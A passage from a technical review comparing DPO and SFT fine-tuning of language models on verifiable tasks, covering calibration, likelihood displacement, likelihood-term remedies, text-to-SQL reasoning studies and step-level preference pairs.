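SFT removed about four-fifths of the calibration error, while DPO removed less than a third. DPO also made confidence slightly less useful for identifying wrong answers. The difference between the methods was large on GSM8K, where the value in the last column was 0.629 after DPO and 0.897 after SFT, although the two models solved nearly the same number of problems.

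Xie and colleagues sorted each model's CommonsenseQA answers by confidence and divided them into tenths. In the second-lowest tenth, the SFT model was right 61% of the time and the DPO model 62%, but their average confidence was 0.61 and 1.000 respectively. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person could use the SFT model's confidence scores to find these questions, but not the DPO model's.

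The empty rejected responses weaken this finding less than they weaken the accuracy comparison, because for classification and for the questions about whether an answer was correct, the rejected response was a wrong label rather than an empty response. The overconfidence also fits the two-label formulas. But Xie and colleagues ran DPO directly on the instruction-tuned model and did not test how much of the good calibration from an SFT stage would remain after a later DPO stage.

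### When the gains are small

The table lists the main results. Each difference is DPO's score minus the score of the SFT run named in the second column, in percentage points.

| Study and model | SFT run compared with DPO | Main weakness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, 7B | The checkpoint before DPO; SFT on the chosen responses lowered its scores | No verifier behind the pairs | AIME 2025 +5.1, LiveCodeBench +7.3, MATH −2.0 |
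| Leng and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | SFT on the better responses | Reward-model labels; search for β but not for SFT settings | AIME 2024 +9.4, AIME 2025 +7.9, AMC +6.9 |
| Leng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Rejection fine-tuning | Fewer correct responses for DPO; likelihood term included | AIME 2024 +1.9, AIME 2025 +5.2, AMC −0.6 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, 4B | Continued SFT with equal computation | One model size, five benchmarks | Single attempt +1.2, all four −0.1 |
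| Li, 1.5B | SFT in place of DPO | Reference solutions for SFT, own samples for DPO | GSM8K −5.3 |
| Li, 7B | SFT in place of DPO | As at 1.5B, plus answer format and one distinct run | GSM8K +7.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, 4B | SFT in place of DPO, same chosen responses | Empty rejected responses; half as many examples for DPO | GSM8K −0.8 |

Small gains have at least three causes. Sometimes SFT has left almost nothing to improve, as on the 37 benchmarks where the models already scored 96% or above, and on MATH, where Olmo 3's score fell. Sometimes the rejected response contains no useful information, as when it is an empty string or, in Feng and Yang's paraphrase task, the opposite label. DPO added 0.18 points to SFT on that task. And sometimes the SFT model was still improving, so more of the same training would have produced much of the gain.

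DPO's larger gains occur when a model still fails many problems and further imitation of good solutions helps less than before or no longer helps. The clearest case is Olmo 3 7B Think, which got worse after SFT on the chosen responses but improved after DPO on the same responses. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, the rejected responses raised a related model's scores by several points. Neither result used pairs labelled by a verifier. Among comparisons that used an answer checker, the best-matched one showed an average advantage of 3.5 points over rejection fine-tuning, but with a loss that included SFT and used every sampled response. None of these studies compares ordinary DPO on answer-checked pairs with continued SFT using equal data, equal tuning and several seeds.

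## How DPO can lower the probability of the correct answer

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose that β = 0.1 and the chosen response is the correct one. During training, its log-probability falls by 4 and the rejected response's falls by 14. The margin is then 10, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, but the model is about 55 times (*e*<sup>4</sup>) less likely to write the correct response.

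*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the DPO loss falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. On tasks with verifiable answers, this distinction depends on whether the probability moves to other correct responses or to wrong ones.

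Displacement is common. Yin and colleagues measured it on programs labelled right or wrong, using three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the chosen programs. DPO lowered it for the chosen programs, the rejected programs and similar versions of both, most of all for the rejected programs. DPO made the chosen programs less likely even when it followed SFT. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), a single pass over 92,900 summarisation pairs made many of the chosen summaries far less likely.

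DPO's objective does not require correct answers to become less likely. In the ideal solution from which DPO is derived, every correct response becomes more likely. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of correct answers. If the responses come from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained one, so it is never positive. Any change to a model therefore makes its old responses less likely on average. But that average includes both correct and incorrect responses, so it can fall while the correct ones become more likely.

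### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect. A training step against a rejected token is an SFT step in reverse. It lowers that token's score and raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

The table shows one such step, of size 1, for a solution that should continue with "12" when the model prefers "14".

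| Next token | Before | After a step against "40" | After a step against "14" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14" (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "12" (right) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| "10" (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| "40" (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The model hardly ever wrote "40", so lowering its probability frees less than one percentage point. The correct token still loses six points, because the step raises the probability of "14". If the rejected token is instead the model's most common mistake, the correct token gains probability.

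DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same set of probabilities, so the upward push offsets the squeeze. After that, the two responses have different preceding text, so nothing offsets the downward push on each later rejected token. Because the model uses the same parameters for both responses, the effects of these pushes spread to the chosen response.

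Ren and Sutherland therefore find that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response when the model already gives the rejected response a low probability, as is often the case when another model or a person wrote the rejected response. The effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. They also found that chosen responses lost more probability when the model had more SFT before DPO.

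Ren and Sutherland tested this with models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from chat datasets. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones. The model's most likely next tokens gained probability instead. Taken at every position in each chosen response, their combined log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO. Many DPO runs make only one pass over the data, which should limit the effect.

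### Pairs that are too similar

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) suggested the first cause of displacement in *Smaug*. They proposed that it occurs when the chosen and rejected responses have a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one into the other. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), they were also among several groups that found that DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

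The gradient formulas show how this can happen. For example, a chosen solution might end in "48 + 24 = 72 clips" and a rejected one in "48 + 24 = 62 clips". The gradients for the identical text before the final number cancel. The model might then give "clips" a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.90 after the wrong one. DPO pushes the word's score up in proportion to 0.05 in the chosen solution and down in proportion to 0.10 in the rejected one. Because the text before the word is almost identical, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and the net effect is to lower the score of "clips". Over a long shared ending, many such small pushes can outweigh the useful push towards "72". The pushes cancel if the ending is equally predictable after both numbers.

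Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one-word responses and a single training prompt. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. After one pass of SFT, they ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, although much of that probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes".

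Their explanation is based on how a model computes scores. The model's internal state is a list of numbers, and each token has a vector of the same length. A token's score is the dot product of the state and the token's vector. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The next table uses made-up vectors with two entries, the first for agreement and the second for mildness. With these vectors, the direction is (1, 2).

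| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −5 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 |
| "Yes" | (2, 1) | +4 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one of their vectors from the other removes most of what they share. The remaining direction happens to favour "Yes", so the model now gives the opposite answer even though the margin has grown by 5.

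For longer responses, the corresponding measure is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If *H*(*y*) is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of a response, then

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues divided two chat datasets by this score, trained on subsets of 512 pairs, and measured how the probability of the chosen responses changed. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always showed more displacement, and chosen responses in the lowest-scoring subsets became more likely. Edit distance did not predict displacement. This weakens the explanation from *Smaug*, though probably less for mathematics than for chat, because a model's right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can share most of their steps.

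In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This could affect pairs from a verifier if a model's wrong attempts are longer than its right ones.

The same researchers also found displacement when they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They used pairs of the models' own responses, and in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, tended to have higher similarity scores than pairs with one of each. By analogy, pairing a right solution with a wrong one should be less likely to cause displacement than ranking two right solutions by style, but these experiments did not include a task with a verifier.

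### Adding a likelihood term

Pang and colleagues developed their method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, because earlier preference training had helped little with reasoning. They added an SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |*y*<sub>w</sub>| is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and α sets the weight of the likelihood term. They tried four values of α between 0.25 and 2 and chose 1, with β = 0.1.

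With these settings, DPO initially pushes on each response with a strength of 0.05, and for a 200-token solution the likelihood term adds only 0.005 (1/200) to the push on the chosen response. DPO's push fades as the margin grows, while the weight of the likelihood term stays the same. The two are equal at a margin of about 29, and beyond that the likelihood term is stronger.

All runs started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, with 30 samples and 10 pairs per GSM8K problem in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

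| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6 | – | – |

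Adding the likelihood term to plain DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11.3 points, or about 149 of the 1,319 questions. Doubling the data raised SFT only to 66.9% and the combined loss to 74.8%, so a shortage of correct examples does not explain why SFT did worse than the combined loss. Running SFT first did not replace the likelihood term. Plain DPO after SFT was less accurate than SFT alone on both GSM8K and MATH, whereas the combined loss reached 73.1% on GSM8K with or without an earlier SFT stage.

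After one round, the combined loss gained about as much as SFT and DPO's separate gains added together. On ARC-Challenge, SFT added 2.0 points, DPO 5.0 and the combination 7.0. The separate gains add up to 15.8 points on GSM8K, where the combination gained 17.5, and to 4.2 points on MATH, where it gained 5.2. The model therefore seems to learn different things from the two losses. The improvement over plain DPO may come partly from what the model learns through SFT, as well as from preventing displacement.

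Pang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of responses during training. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of chosen responses, especially after SFT, while the combined loss raised them. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew in every case, so it could not have shown this difference. SFT on the chosen responses also raised the log-probabilities of rejected ones, to almost the same level. The model was becoming more likely to write similar solutions, including wrong ones, which may be why SFT gained less than the combined loss. Ren and Sutherland saw a weaker effect in chat data, where SFT slightly raised the log-probabilities of rejected responses at first and then lowered them.

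Changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen responses do not reliably predict accuracy. Plain DPO barely changed these log-probabilities on either ARC-Challenge or MATH, yet accuracy rose by 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge and stayed flat on MATH.

These results are from 2024. Newer models as small as Qwen3-4B already solve most of GSM8K before any fine-tuning, so a likelihood term could improve their scores far less.

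### A collapse in code completion

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) report a case in which DPO did much worse than SFT. Their models fill a gap in a program given the code before and after it, like autocomplete in a code editor. The chosen response is the developer's original code. For the rejected response, recent GPT-5 models altered that code by inventing a method, parameter, variable or import that does not exist. About 100,000 such pairs were available to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

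The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps, and a completion counts as correct only if it matches the developer's code exactly, apart from spacing. The table includes ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss and needs no reference model.

| Model | Before (%) | SFT on chosen (%) | DPO (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

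SFT scored within a point of ORPO without using the rejected responses, and DPO made both models much worse than they were before training. At 3 billion parameters, however, DPO beat SFT on all three parts of HumanEval-Infilling, a small Python test, though on one part it won by only one problem.

Erfanian and colleagues blame over-long output. SFT trains the model to stop where the gap ends, but DPO can reward any continuation that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs on too far. This mechanism is plausible because, if both responses end with the same stop marker, DPO raises the marker's probability after the right code and lowers it after the wrong code. As with "clips", the net effect can be a decrease.

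But length explains only a small part of the collapse. Cutting each completion to the number of lines in the developer's code raised the 7-billion-parameter DPO model's score only from 24.2% to 25.8%, while the SFT model scored 61.8%. The cut also raised the DPO model's textual similarity to the developer's code, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.36 to 0.62, while SFT scored 0.85. So the DPO completions were far too long, but most of what remained after the cut was also wrong, or at least different from the developer's code.

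Displacement could explain the rest. The paired responses differ in only one or two names, and the rejected ones come from other models, so the pairs fit the conditions described in both *Smaug* and the work of Ren and Sutherland. But the paper does not report the log-probabilities needed to check this. Unsuitable training settings could also be responsible. Erfanian and colleagues give no value for β and list a single learning rate, 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, about seven times the rate that Pang and colleagues used. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on such pairs, but not that it always will.

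### When a lower probability does no harm

Accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct responses. The chosen response is only one of them, and if it is long, its probability is tiny from the start. A fall of 4 in the log-probability of a 200-token solution could come from each token's probability slipping from 0.90 to 0.88. In that case, the model may word its solutions a little differently but still solve the problem just as often. If the whole fall occurs at the one token that decides the answer, that token's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.016, and the model will usually get the problem wrong.

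As in the example with three possible responses, the effect of displacement depends on whether the responses that gain probability are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that displacement is more harmful in mathematics because few responses are correct. That is true of all possible responses, but many of those a strong model is likely to write may be correct. The danger is also high on tests such as Delulu that accept only one wording, because a shift to an equally good answer counts as an error.

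Keeping the chosen response's probability high is not a good goal in itself. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, then compared the likelihood of the better responses with how often a reward model scored the trained model's output above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Higher likelihood did not consistently bring better output, and a curve fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and better results on new prompts, while higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts. The tasks were mostly open-ended, so the best level for mathematics could be different.

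### Weighing the remedies

The likelihood term has the strongest evidence on tasks with a verifier. It helped on all three of Pang and colleagues' benchmarks, and in the sweep by Leng and colleagues it prevented a large loss of accuracy in one model. It also adds little computation, because DPO already computes the log-probability it needs. However, giving the term too much weight turns the method back into SFT. Yin and colleagues adjust the weight automatically. Their loss is mostly SFT while the model assigns the chosen response a low probability, and it shifts towards DPO as that probability rises. If DPO then lowers the probability, the loss shifts back towards SFT.

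DPO-Positive, the method proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda \max(0,\, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used weights λ between 5 and 500. With λ = 5, the penalty in the opening example is 20, which reduces the margin from 10 to −10 and raises the loss to 1.31. Under plain DPO, the same change would have lowered the loss. Displacement can still occur with the penalty, because the loss at λ = 5 still falls if the rejected response's log-probability drops more than six times as far as the chosen one's.

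*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is near zero, and that rejected responses still dominate training. The first objection matters less for long solutions, because their probabilities are always near zero. The penalty also depends on the ratio to the reference probability, so a 55-fold fall incurs the same penalty whatever the reference probability is.

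Filtering out pairs with similar responses addresses the cause. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term, which had also prevented the drop. Results were similar when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback on hard problems, where pairs are already scarce. Filtering could also remove pairs whose solutions differ by a single wrong step, and those pairs may be the most informative.

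A smaller learning rate limits how far the model moves but does not change the direction. Razin and colleagues assume extremely small steps in their analysis and still predict displacement. Pang and colleagues used a rate of only 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and their chosen responses still became less likely without the likelihood term. A low rate is sensible for DPO, but it does not replace the other remedies.

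Two further proposals target the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a model trained with the standard procedure 69% of the time. Rejected responses in chat are often still reasonable, but in mathematics this procedure would train the model on wrong solutions. Sampling the rejected responses from the model itself also ensures that they are not unlikely, without that risk. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises the response that the reference model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. On a task with a verifier, that response may well be correct, so it would make sense to check it first.

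When an answer checker labels the preference pairs, the evidence favours sampling both responses from the current model, adding a likelihood term to the loss and using a low learning rate. If the chosen responses still become less probable and accuracy also falls, filtering the pairs by similarity is worth trying.

### Which training curves reveal harm

The loss, the margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin can all improve during catastrophic displacement. A positive margin also does not mean that the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) found that most of the preference-trained models it tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by probability on common chat datasets. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.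 This failure is separate from displacement, but neither is visible from the margin.

Developers can check for displacement by plotting the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on pairs held out from training. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response makes long and short responses comparable. Developers can also plot the probability of the most likely token at each position, as Ren and Sutherland did, to see whether probability is concentrating on those tokens.

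Shi and colleagues recommend plotting two more curves, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten. If entropy rises while the chosen responses become less likely, their tokens are still candidates alongside others. If entropy starts to fall, probability is concentrating on other tokens. The second curve is the total probability of the ten tokens. When it falls, output becomes more random, and the model may, for example, switch languages mid-response.

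On tasks with a verifier, developers can also measure the harm by sampling solutions to held-out problems every few hundred steps and checking them. Pang and colleagues set aside 1,000 training problems to decide when to stop training. Recording response length and the share of responses without a readable answer helps to distinguish a loss of problem-solving ability from a failure to stop or follow the answer format. If accuracy holds steady while the chosen responses become less likely, the displacement is probably harmless. If accuracy also falls, the run needs a likelihood term, different pairs or an earlier stop.

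## Written reasoning and the location of the error

A verifier gives one verdict on a whole response, usually by checking only the final answer. DPO applies that verdict to every token. If a solution has five steps and only the third is wrong, DPO penalises all five. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure.

DPO gives every token in a response the same weight in the gradient, whether or not the token contributed to the error. The gradients from identical openings cancel, but two independently sampled solutions soon differ in wording. One might begin "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" and the other "There are 48 rolls in total". If only the first solution reaches the right answer, DPO favours its opening over the other, even though both are correct.

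Over many pairs, such errors partly average out. If a correct step is equally common in right and wrong solutions, DPO raises and lowers its probability equally often, whereas it mostly lowers the probability of a mistake. With few pairs, a lot of noise remains. *MDPO* (2025) attributes DPO's marginal improvements in mathematics to this noise, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise calls answer-level preferences too coarse for complex problems. A study of database queries found that DPO worked better with long written reasoning, although by this argument such reasoning should make DPO less effective.

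### Ten models on database queries

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on the 9,428 training questions of Bird. In one condition, the SFT targets were the dataset's reference queries, about 44 tokens long and without explanation. In the other, the targets were worked solutions averaging about 404 tokens, which GPT-4o-mini generated from each question and its reference query, 16 per question.

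They then sampled 16 responses per training question from each SFT model, ran the queries, and paired one correct response with one incorrect response. This gave about 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model. They ran DPO on these pairs for eight passes with β = 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,534 development questions, using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token.

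| Model | Query only: SFT | Query only: DPO | With reasoning: SFT | With reasoning: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 60.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
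| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| CodeS 15B | 58.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 61.1 |

With written reasoning, DPO raised the accuracy of all ten models, by an average of 2.6 points. With bare queries, it raised the accuracy of four models and lowered that of six, for an average change of −0.2 points. The largest fall was 1.3 points, or 20 questions, which is about one standard error on a test of this size. The bare-query results therefore show that DPO had little effect.

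When Liu and colleagues sampled responses instead of decoding greedily, DPO improved all ten models even when they wrote queries without reasoning. The average gain was 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 points with reasoning. DPO probably produced the smaller gain by concentrating probability on queries the models already favoured, which improves random samples but leaves the most likely query unchanged.

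Written reasoning made almost no difference to scores after SFT alone. Five models scored higher with it and five scored lower, and the average difference was 0.1 points. After DPO, the models that wrote out their reasoning scored 2.9 points higher on average than those that did not.

DPO corrected 86 of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers with bare queries and 145 with reasoning, while it introduced new errors at a similar rate in both conditions. Joins, which combine rows from different tables, improved more than most other common sources of error. DPO fixed 12 of 77 faulty joins without reasoning and 18 of 56 with it. Two tables often connect only through a third, and the model can identify that table in its written reasoning before it starts the query.

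The comparison is not perfectly controlled. SFT with reasoning had 16 targets per question, compared with one for SFT without it. Liu and colleagues chose SFT checkpoints on the same development questions they used for the results, and they did not run continued SFT or rejection fine-tuning. Their verifier also mislabelled some correct queries that timed out when many ran at once. Still, the pattern held on Spider, an easier benchmark that yielded only 100 to 300 pairs per model. There, DPO added 1.4 to 3.3 points to three models with reasoning and changed their accuracy by −0.6 to 0.1 points without it.

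### Why reasoning might help DPO

Liu and colleagues give three explanations, which they tested on Qwen2.5 7B: reasoning reduces reward hacking, helps the model tell right responses from wrong ones, and lets DPO make better use of additional samples.

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The score here is DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. With bare queries, the average implicit reward of the model's own samples kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. With reasoning, reward and accuracy levelled off together. Liu and colleagues interpret the continued rise with bare queries as a false indication that the model's output was still improving.

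That interpretation is too strong, because this average is just β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It rises whenever the model moves further from the reference, whether or not the move helps. The curves show that the bare-query model kept moving away after this had stopped helping.

The queries themselves are better evidence of instability. Without reasoning, DPO lengthened the average query from 173 to 219 characters and raised the share that failed to run from 2.0% to 19.6%, whereas with reasoning the length barely changed and the share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. Accuracy was also more sensitive to β without reasoning. It was 57.6%, 59.0% and 57.8% at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 61.6% to 61.9% with reasoning. Adding a likelihood term to DPO without reasoning raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.0%, which suggests that instability explains some of the difference, but this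 was still below the 61.9% that plain DPO reached with reasoning.

To test the second explanation, Liu and colleagues measured how often each model gave the correct response in a pair a higher implicit reward than the incorrect one. The reasoning model did so more often and more consistently. Both models scored the same queries, but the reasoning model had generated them, so the bare-query model was scoring another model's output. A model that ranks responses better also may not write better ones, as Hosseini and colleagues found with their model for ranking solutions.

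The third explanation, scaling, describes the benefit more than it explains it. Collecting more samples to build preference pairs helped DPO only when the responses included reasoning. At test time, a majority vote over two responses with reasoning matched a vote over 16 queries without reasoning. But at the average lengths in the training data, the two responses total about 808 tokens and the 16 queries about 704, so using fewer samples does not reduce the amount of output.

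Liu and colleagues also asked whether the benefit came from GPT-4o-mini's ability. They had weaker and stronger models write the reasoning, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9 | 59.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3 | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.4 | 61.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 62.5 | 3.2 |

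The gain of 18.2 points brought the model only to 59.1%, about the same as the 58.8% that SFT on bare queries had already reached. SFT on poor reasoning had lowered the model's accuracy, and DPO mostly restored it. This recovery cannot explain the last row, where DPO added 3.2 points to an SFT model already at 59.3%. The model also does not seem to have acquired a stronger model's skill with databases, since none of the four writers scored above 55.3% on Bird when prompted directly.

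### Support and a counterexample

*ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o wrote the SFT data and the first set of preference pairs. For later rounds of DPO, the trained model wrote new responses, and the verifier again ran the queries. The table gives accuracy on Bird.

| Reasoning | SFT (%) | DPO on GPT-4o's responses (%) | DPO on the model's own responses (%) |
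|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | – | 60.0 |
| Short | 58.5 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Detailed, with sub-questions | 58.1 | 66.3 | 68.5 |

More detailed reasoning brought a larger gain, most of it before the model trained on its own responses. A 32-billion-parameter model showed nearly the same progression with detailed reasoning, from 59.7% to 66.2% and then 68.3%.

A more recent result suggests the opposite. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to write reasoning for every query. DPO then lowered its greedy accuracy from 56.9% to 54.0% on Bird and from 84.6% to 69.1% on Spider. For a version that never wrote reasoning, DPO raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Bird and 0.4 on Spider. These figures are averages of three runs that varied little, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

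Majority-vote accuracy over eight samples fell much less, from 59.8% to 59.6% on Bird and from 87.1% to 83.3% on Spider, so the damage was mainly to the model's single most likely response. Responses stayed almost the same length, which rules out the over-long output seen in other DPO failures. The paper notes the instability but does not trace its cause. Written reasoning often makes DPO more useful for database queries, but it does not guarantee a gain.

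### Finding the step that went wrong

Written reasoning at least makes it possible to locate an error. Suppose a bakery makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls for $3 each and the rest for $1 each. It takes in $90 + $18 = $108. A model gives the wrong answer in five steps, and for each step the developer samples four new continuations from that point:

| Step | The model's solution | Correct continuations out of four |
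|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | 3 |
| 2 | 30 × $3 = $90 | 3 |
| 3 | 48 + 30 = 78 rolls left | 0 |
| 4 | 78 × $1 = $78 | 0 |
| 5 | $90 + $78 = $168 | 0 |

Only step 3 contains a mistake. Steps 4 and 5 apply correct arithmetic to the wrong number from step 3, yet whole-response DPO would penalise them, along with steps 1 and 2. In the continuations, the model usually reaches the correct answer from the end of step 2 but never from the end of step 3.

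The developer can now build a narrower pair, with the question and steps 1 and 2 as the prompt. The rejected response is step 3 alone, and the chosen response is a correct continuation: "48 − 30 = 18 rolls left. 18 × $1 = $18. $90 + $18 = $108." Because steps 1 and 2 are part of the prompt, the loss no longer directly raises or lowers their probability. An ordinary answer checker is enough, since it only has to check the continuations' final answers.

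Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced this procedure in *SELF-EXPLORE* and called the first step without a successful continuation the "first pit". They compared it with DPO on whole responses, starting both from a model trained with rejection fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 37.7% on MATH when trained on step-level pairs, against 74.8% and 34.9% with whole-response pairs. The differences are about 48 questions out of 1,319 and 138 out of 5,000. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, which adds some uncertainty to the smaller differences.

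Accuracy was highest when the rejected response contained only the first wrong step and the chosen response contained the complete continuation to the right answer. Rejecting the later steps as well reduced accuracy to 75.9% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH. Choosing only the next correct step, instead of the complete continuation, reduced it to 75.7% and 35.8%.

When Hwang and colleagues first ran DPO, they included the concluding sentence, "The answer is ...", in the rejected responses. The trained model often ended with an unrelated answer that contradicted its own reasoning, so they removed the conclusion from all rejected responses, including those in the whole-response baseline.

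Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO, also from 2024, is a similar method. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, Step-DPO starts from a series of correct steps and contrasts a correct next step with the first incorrect one. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it relies on stronger models to find the errors, so it needs more than an answer checker. The version in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels steps with a separate scoring model trained on eight sampled completions per step.

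Training on both the chosen and rejected steps also seems to work better than SFT on the chosen step alone. *PRO-Step* (2026) used DPO and SFT to train models on the same step-level data, for questions that require several searches. DPO had the highest average score, but it led SFT by only 12.5% to 11.3% on MuSiQue, a difficult test of combining facts.

### Irrelevant steps and the value of more data

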